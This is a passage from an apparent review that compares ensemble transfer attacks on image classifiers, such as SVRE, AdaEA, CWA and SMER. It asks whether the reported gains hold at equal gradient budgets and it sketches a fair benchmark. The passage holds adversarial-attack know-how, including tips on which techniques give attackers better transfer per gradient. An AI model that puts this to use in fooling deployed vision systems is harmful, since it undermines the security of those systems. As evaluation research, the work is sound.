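SEA uses the same number of gradient evaluations as plain averaging over a fixed set of surrogates. Most other attacks use more, up to nine times as many, but their papers usually compare attacks at an equal number of outer steps. A gain measured this way may come from the method or from the extra gradients.

### The cost of one outer step

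The table counts gradient evaluations for $K$ surrogates. SVRE takes $M$ inner steps per outer step, and SEA draws $m$ models. The counts follow the published procedures, so an optimized implementation could need fewer passes.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | With four surrogates | Additional passes with four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $K$ | 4 | none |
| SEA | $m$ | 4 | none |
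| CWA without its reverse step | $K$ | 4 | none |
| CWA | $2K$ | 8 | none |
| AdaEA | $2K$ | 8 | 16 forward passes |
| HEAT | $2K$ | 8 | 16 forward passes |
| SMER | $4K$ | 16 | 64 forward passes |
| NAMEA | $8K$ | 32 | 16 attention maps |
| SVRE | $K+2M$ | 36 | none |
| SVRE with stored gradients | $K+M$ | 20 | none |

SVRE needs $K$ evaluations for the ensemble gradient and two for each of the $M$ inner steps, one at the trial image and one at the current image. Xiong and colleagues put the total at nine times that of plain averaging, but they could have lowered it. The current image does not change during an inner loop, so each surrogate's gradient there needs computing only once. Storing these $K$ gradients leaves one new evaluation per inner step. If the ensemble loss is the average of the surrogates' losses, the ensemble gradient is the average of the stored gradients, and the total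 falls to $K+M$. If the ensemble averages logits instead, the ensemble gradient needs its own backward passes, and the total is at most $2K+M$, or 24. The resulting images would be the same unless the base attack resizes the image at random, because each evaluation then uses a new size.

AdaEA computes each surrogate's gradient for its trial steps, then computes the gradient of the loss at the weighted logits. It cannot derive this second gradient from the trial-step gradients, because weighting the logits gives all the surrogates a common error term. If AdaEA weighted the losses instead, it could reuse the trial-step gradients and save four of its eight gradient evaluations. HEAT computes gradients at the current image and again at its trial image, and its coherence weights require the same 16 losses as AdaEA's weights.

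At each of the 16 inner steps, the SMER procedure that Tang and colleagues published runs a forward pass through all four surrogates on the trial image to compute the reward that updates their weights. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass in most networks, so three forward passes take about as long as one gradient evaluation. On this conversion, an outer step takes the equivalent of 13.3 gradient evaluations for AdaEA and HEAT and 37.3 for SMER, which is slightly more than for SVRE. More than half of SMER's computation therefore goes into updating weights that can have little effect, because the attack normalises each surrogate's gradient.

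A few published comparisons happen to use nearly equal computation. HEAT and AdaEA require the same amount per step. NAMEA takes 32 to 48 evaluations, depending on how much computation each attention map needs, so its lead over SMER does not come from much more computation. In the AdaEA paper, Chen and colleagues ran SVRE with four inner steps, which takes 12 evaluations compared with AdaEA's 13.3. None of these comparisons includes plain averaging at equal computation.

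### Ninety steps of plain averaging

Xiong and colleagues tested plain averaging with the same number of gradient evaluations as SVRE. They ran it with MI-FGSM for 90 steps on four surrogates, which takes 360 gradient evaluations, as many as SVRE uses in ten outer steps. Its success rate on unseen models fell gradually as the runs grew longer and remained far below SVRE's. SVRE's advantage over plain averaging therefore does not come from the number of gradients alone.

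The paper does not state the step size of the long runs. Its algorithm sets the step size to $\epsilon/T$, which is 0.18/255 for 90 steps. If the long runs kept the usual 1.6/255 instead, a colour value could reach the perturbation limit after ten steps and spend the other 80 at the limit or moving back from it. In either case, the attack keeps fitting the image to the same four surrogates, so weaker transfer is unsurprising.

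The momentum setting may also have hurt the long runs. With a decay factor of 1, the running sum keeps every past gradient at full weight. The newest gradient makes up about a tenth of the sum after 10 steps and a ninetieth after 90, so the attack responds less and less to the current image. Xiong and colleagues chose SVRE's number of inner steps from a sweep but describe no separate tuning for the long runs.

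An attacker could also use the extra gradients for something other than more steps. With four surrogates, 36 evaluations per outer step are enough to average the gradients of nine altered copies of the image, or to take eight look-ahead steps with the exact ensemble gradient before computing the gradient that updates the real image. The attacker could instead average over 36 different surrogates. The SVRE paper doesn't test the exact look-ahead or the larger ensemble, but its results tables allow an approximate comparison with averaging over altered copies.

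### Using the gradients on altered copies

With its five brightness copies of the image, SI-TI-DIM raises the cost of plain averaging over four surrogates to 20 evaluations per outer step. SVRE with TI-DIM, which lacks these copies, needs 36. Yet plain averaging with the copies has the higher average success rate in every group of targets that Xiong and colleagues tested:

| Targets | Plain averaging with SI-TI-DIM | SVRE with TI-DIM |
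|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNNs (three surrogates) | 97.1%, 15 evaluations | 96.1%, 27 evaluations |
| Adversarially trained CNNs | 94.4%, 20 evaluations | 93.0%, 36 evaluations |
| Nine defences | 89.8%, 20 evaluations | 86.1%, 36 evaluations |

It is ahead on 15 of the 16 individual targets. An attacker who already uses TI-DIM should therefore add the brightness copies before adding SVRE. Adding SVRE to SI-TI-DIM gains another 3.0 points on the adversarially trained CNNs but increases the number of evaluations per outer step from 20 to 180.

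Chen and colleagues compared their attack, CWA, with SVRE and several single-model techniques. The next table gives their average results with four ordinary ResNets as surrogates. All the attacks use momentum, and the computation figures assume each method's default settings. Wang and He's variance tuning samples 20 neighbours of each image.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Twelve CNNs | Three transformers | Eight adversarially trained networks |
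|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| Plain averaging with random resizing | 40 | 92.6% | 69.9% | 37.4% |
| CWA without its reverse step | 40 | 95.2% | 55.0% | 36.8% |
| CWA | 80 | 95.0% | 53.1% | 36.7% |
| SVRE | 360 | 93.6% | 66.5% | 37.0% |
| Plain averaging with variance tuning | 840 | 95.5% | 83.5% | 44.5% |

Random resizing needs no additional gradients and does about as well as SVRE, which takes nine times the computation. It is 1.0 point behind on CNNs and 3.4 points ahead on transformers. In a second experiment with three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152 as surrogates, random resizing beat SVRE on 14 of the 16 ordinary targets.

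Variance tuning has the best averages but uses more than twice as many gradients as SVRE. With eight neighbours instead of 20, it would use exactly 360 gradients, which would make it a natural comparison for SVRE, but the CWA experiments do not include that version.

AdaEA does no better in this kind of comparison. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report an average of 54.8% for AdaEA with MI-FGSM and 72.4% for plain averaging with random resizing, which uses less than a third as much computation per step. SMER's result depends on the target. With four CNN surrogates, plain averaging with TI-DIM beats SMER with MI-FGSM by 83.1% to 62.1% on adversarially trained CNNs but loses by 57.9% to 64.6% on robust ViTs.

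An attacker can combine ensemble methods with these transformations, and the combination often performs best. But a test against plain averaging that uses no transformations and a fraction of the computation cannot show that the ensemble method is a good use of the extra gradients.

### CWA with half as many steps

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing CWA with other attacks at an equal number of steps is unfair because CWA uses twice as much computation per step as plain averaging. They varied the number of steps, $T$, and measured average success over their 31 targets. They report that CWA outperforms the other attacks at any number of iterations, even when CWA takes only five. With six surrogates, five steps of CWA and ten of plain averaging both use 60 gradient evaluations, while ten steps of SVRE would use 540.

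The attacks also differ in step size. CWA's outer step is 3.2/255, twice the standard 1.6/255, so CWA can change an image more on average without exceeding the limit. For example, a colour value that rises in six of ten steps and falls in four ends up 3.2/255 from its original value with the standard step and 6.4/255 with CWA's, unless it reaches the limit on the way. Five CWA steps add up to 16/255, as do ten standard ones, so comparing five steps of CWA with ten of plain averaging is fair in this respect too. The main results are less fair because every attack takes ten steps, and the paper does not test plain averaging with the larger step.

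CWA's sequential steps alone require no more computation than plain averaging. When the surrogates included robust networks, these steps roughly doubled the success rate on adversarially trained targets. A larger step size is unlikely to explain a gain this large, but dividing each gradient by its length might.

Zhang and colleagues' sequential attack also outperformed averaging logits, with apparently the same number of gradients. There is therefore stronger evidence at equal computation for using surrogates one at a time than for the more elaborate procedures built around it. CWA's reverse step doubles the computation and slightly lowers all three averages in the table above.

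### Where the papers disagree

SVRE's reported effect ranges from a clear gain to a large loss. The table gives SVRE's difference from plain averaging in percentage points, with MI-FGSM as the base attack. "Mixed" means AdaEA's default surrogates, two CNNs and two small ViTs.

| Experiment | Surrogates | Images and limit | CNN targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | three CNNs | ImageNet, 16/255 | +9.5 | not tested |
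| Chen and colleagues, CWA paper | four ResNets | ImageNet, 16/255 | +7.7 | +8.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | mixed | ImageNet, 16/255 | +3.6 | −3.7 |
| Zou and colleagues | mixed | ImageNet, 8/255 | +5.2 | −2.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, AdaEA paper | mixed | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −14.1 | −14.0 |

The first four rows are consistent with each other. SVRE gains several points when the surrogates are CNNs. With mixed surrogates, it gains less on CNN targets and does worse than plain averaging on ViT targets, despite using about nine times the computation. Two groups found this pattern under different perturbation limits.

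The last row does not fit. The AdaEA paper gives SVRE's default as four inner steps, but the default is four per surrogate, or 16 here. The shorter loop cannot explain the whole loss, because in Xiong and colleagues' sweep, success started at the plain-averaging level and rose as they added inner steps. The AdaEA experiments also used smaller images and 20 steps of 2/255 instead of ten of 1.6/255.

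SVRE also gives odd results with stronger base attacks in that paper. Replacing I-FGSM with MI-FGSM raises plain averaging from 28.00% to 37.07% but lowers SVRE from 30.06% to 23.04%, barely above its 21.31% with single-step FGSM. With random resizing, plain averaging reaches 72.44% and SVRE only 33.49%. In the SVRE paper, momentum and random resizing both helped SVRE. A fault in the rerun, or a momentum setting that does not suit 20 steps, seems a more likely explanation for this 39-point gap than a real disadvantage of SVRE.

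In the AdaEA experiment on ImageNet with I-FGSM, SVRE's success rate is on average 0.01 points higher than that of plain averaging, and the difference is less than 0.7 points on every target. Tang and colleagues tested the same surrogates with I-FGSM at 16/255 and found that SVRE gained 5.4 points on CNNs and lost 6.5 on ViTs. Those two effects would nearly cancel in an overall average, but the AdaEA results for individual targets show neither.

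AdaEA's gains are also smaller in other groups' experiments. With MI-FGSM, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 17.7 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with the same surrogates, Tang and colleagues found gains of 0.6 points on CNNs and 3.9 on ViTs, while Zou and colleagues found gains of 4.6 and 5.0. With five surrogates and a perturbation limit of 4/255, Zheng and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points. AdaEA thus seems to help a little on ImageNet, but it requires more than three times as much computation as plain averaging.

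Tang and colleagues also report results in which AdaEA does much worse than plain averaging. With four CNN surrogates and MI-FGSM, the success rates on adversarially trained CNNs are 37.0% for AdaEA, 44.0% for plain averaging, 54.2% for SVRE and 62.1% for SMER. But the plain-averaging and SVRE figures come from the SVRE paper. The two papers share nine targets and four base attacks, and all 72 figures for these two methods agree after rounding. SVRE draws its surrogates at random, so an independent run could not have reproduced its 36 results to the decimal.

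The ranking therefore compares attacks from different programs, and results on one defence suggest that the programs' targets differed too. On Bit-R, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, AdaEA with MI-FGSM scores 69.8% and SMER 83.2%, while the copied figures are 39.7% for plain averaging and 43.4% for SVRE. If these figures are comparable, AdaEA beats plain averaging by 30 points on Bit-R but loses to it by 7 on R&P and on the adversarially trained CNNs. A weaker version of Bit-R in the newer program would more easily explain this pattern, and would also inflate SMER's lead.

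Their experiments with mixed surrogates are better evidence, because the SVRE paper has no such results that they could have copied. In these experiments, SMER with MI-FGSM beats plain averaging by 9.0 points on CNNs and 9.9 on ViTs. Zou and colleagues found similar gains of 8.0 and 9.1 points. A second group has therefore replicated SMER's advantage with mixed surrogates, but neither group gave plain averaging as much computation as SMER.

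### An independent benchmark

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues run the attacks in one framework, and they did not develop any of these ensemble methods themselves. The surrogates are four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and the perturbation limit is 16/255. Each attack takes ten outer steps, but the number of gradients computed is not equal across attacks.

The review's overall averages include the four surrogates, which nearly every attack fools, so the table gives averages for only the nine unseen targets. The computation figures again assume default settings.

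| Attack | Cost per image | Four transformers | Five defences | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40 | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 360 | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| AdaEA | about 133 | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| CWA | 80 | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| SMER | about 373 | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |

None of the four methods beats plain averaging by as much as half a percentage point, although all of them use more computation. Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weights are suboptimal and that the four methods outperform simple ensembles, but in their results only AdaEA beats plain averaging, by about four images in a thousand.

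CWA loses 14.7 points on transformers, compared with 5.2 in its own paper with four ResNet surrogates. It fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on only 87.1% of images, compared with at least 99.9% for the other three. If the program processes the surrogates in the listed order, the ResNet-50 comes first, and CWA's large inner steps on later surrogates could undo the ResNet-50's contribution.

SMER's result is harder to reconcile with other experiments. It gains 0.9 points on transformers in the review, but Tang and colleagues reported a gain of 11.7 points on robust ViTs, using MI-FGSM and a different set of four CNNs as surrogates. The targets also differ, and SMER's success rate on its own surrogates in the review is only 95% to 97%, so its settings may not have been the best for this ensemble.

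The benchmark also contains no mixed ensemble, for which AdaEA was designed, and no adversarially trained surrogates, on which CWA's largest gains depend. All the ordinary CNNs serve as surrogates, so the benchmark cannot test transfer to unseen ordinary CNNs, where SVRE and CWA have done best. It does show that none of the four methods is a safe replacement for plain averaging when the surrogates are ordinary CNNs and the target is a transformer or a defended model.

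Changing the surrogates had a far larger effect than changing how the attack combined them. MBA fine-tunes a network, samples several versions of it and maximises their average loss. In the review, it reached 63.0% on the same nine targets. DRA, which fine-tunes a single ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data more closely, reached 82.2%. With ten steps on one network, DRA needs 10 gradient evaluations per image, a quarter as many as plain averaging. These counts exclude the fine-tuning, which an attacker does only once for any number of images.

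### Equal target queries

SVRE, AdaEA, CWA, HEAT, NAMEA, SMER and SEA send no queries to the target while crafting an image. Experiments that compare them therefore use equal queries, namely zero, unless the researchers used the targets to choose the settings. Xiong and colleagues' sweep to choose $M$ took 27,000 queries to their test targets for each base attack (nine values, three targets and 1,000 images). Chen and colleagues chose CWA's two inner step sizes by average success over all 31 targets, so each setting they tried took 31,000 queries. A real attacker with an unseen target would not have this information. The competing attacks used the settings from their own papers, which nobody had tuned to these 31 targets.

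BASES sends queries for every image, so it should be compared with other attacks that may query the target. It beat GFCS with far fewer queries but used 200 gradient evaluations for each one. BASES therefore suits an attacker who must avoid notice and has ample computing time. The published results do not show which attack is better when both queries and computation are limited.

Any transfer attack can also use queries more simply by sending several adversarial versions of an image and stopping at the first success. Attacks that sample their surrogates at random, such as SVRE, SMER and SEA, produce a different version on every run. Extra queries help less when the runs fail on the same source images. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 40% of images, succeeds half the time on another 40%, and never succeeds on the rest. Its success rate is 60% with one query, 70% with two, and at most 80%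 with any number. If every image instead had a 60% chance of success on each run, two queries would give 84%.

With equal weights and the same budgets, this simple strategy would also be the control that the BASES experiments lack.

### The claims at a matched budget

In this table, "supported" means that the method outperformed a competing method that used about the same computation, and "contradicted" means that a competing method did at least as well with the same computation or less. For BASES, the label also takes the number of queries into account.

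| Claimed gain | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SVRE over longer runs of plain averaging | Supported | 360 gradient evaluations each, but no tuning of the long runs |
| SVRE as the best use of the extra gradients | Contradicted | Brightness copies do better with fewer gradients, and random resizing does about as well |
| SVRE on ViTs with mixed surrogates and MI-FGSM | Contradicted | Plain averaging does better in two groups' experiments |
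| AdaEA over plain averaging | Untested | Small gains on ImageNet at over three times the cost |
| CWA's sequential steps with robust surrogates | Supported | Same number of gradients, though with a larger step size |
| CWA on transformers with only ordinary CNN surrogates | Contradicted | Losses in its own paper and in the 2026 review |
| HEAT over AdaEA | Supported by one paper | Equal cost, but inconsistent CIFAR-10 figures |
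| SMER over plain averaging | Untested | Gains with mixed surrogates in two papers, none in the 2026 review |
| NAMEA over SMER | Supported by one paper | Similar cost |
| HEAT and NAMEA over plain averaging | Untested | At least three and eight times the cost |
| SEA over a fixed set of four | Supported | Same number of gradients, but a pool of twenty models |
| Min-max weights and TA-MOO against a known ensemble | Supported | Same number of gradients, but little or no gain on other networks |
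| BASES over GFCS | Supported for queries, untested for computation | Same surrogates, but 200 gradient evaluations per query |

### A fair test

A fair test would start with a pool of CNNs and transformers, both ordinary and adversarially trained. Researchers would divide the pool into possible surrogates, development targets for choosing settings, and final targets reserved for the end. Final targets closely related to a surrogate, such as a larger version of the same network, need a separate group because success on them is weak evidence that an attack works on unfamiliar models.

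Every attack would then run at several budgets, for example 40, 80, 160 and 360 gradient evaluations per image, with forward passes counted by their measured computation. Using several budgets is more informative than using one, because an attack that leads at 360 evaluations may trail at 40. Fine-tuning, memory and running time need separate figures because they have no common unit. Each attack should also get the same number of trials on the development targets for tuning its settings, including step size and decay factor.

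Plain averaging should also be tuned to use its budget well. At 360 evaluations with four surrogates, the baselines would include 90 steps at both step sizes, ten steps with nine transformed copies of the image, and ten steps with the exact ensemble look-ahead. Two controls that need little computation would separate ideas that existing attacks combine. One would average normalised gradients without sequential steps, and the other would visit the surrogates in random order without adaptive weights. Attacks that use a larger pool of surrogates would be compared with fixed sets drawn from that pool.

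For attacks that query the target, the test would measure success after zero, one, five and fifty queries at each computing budget. For comparison, transfer attacks would send a new image with each query.

The test should repeat all this for many randomly drawn ensembles, because the choice of surrogates can matter more than the method, as it did for SMER. The analysis should also compare attacks image by image. If the outcomes of two attacks differ on 10% of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is about one percentage point. In the 2026 review, CWA did worse than plain averaging on the nine unseen targets, and every other difference from plain averaging was smaller than that standard error.
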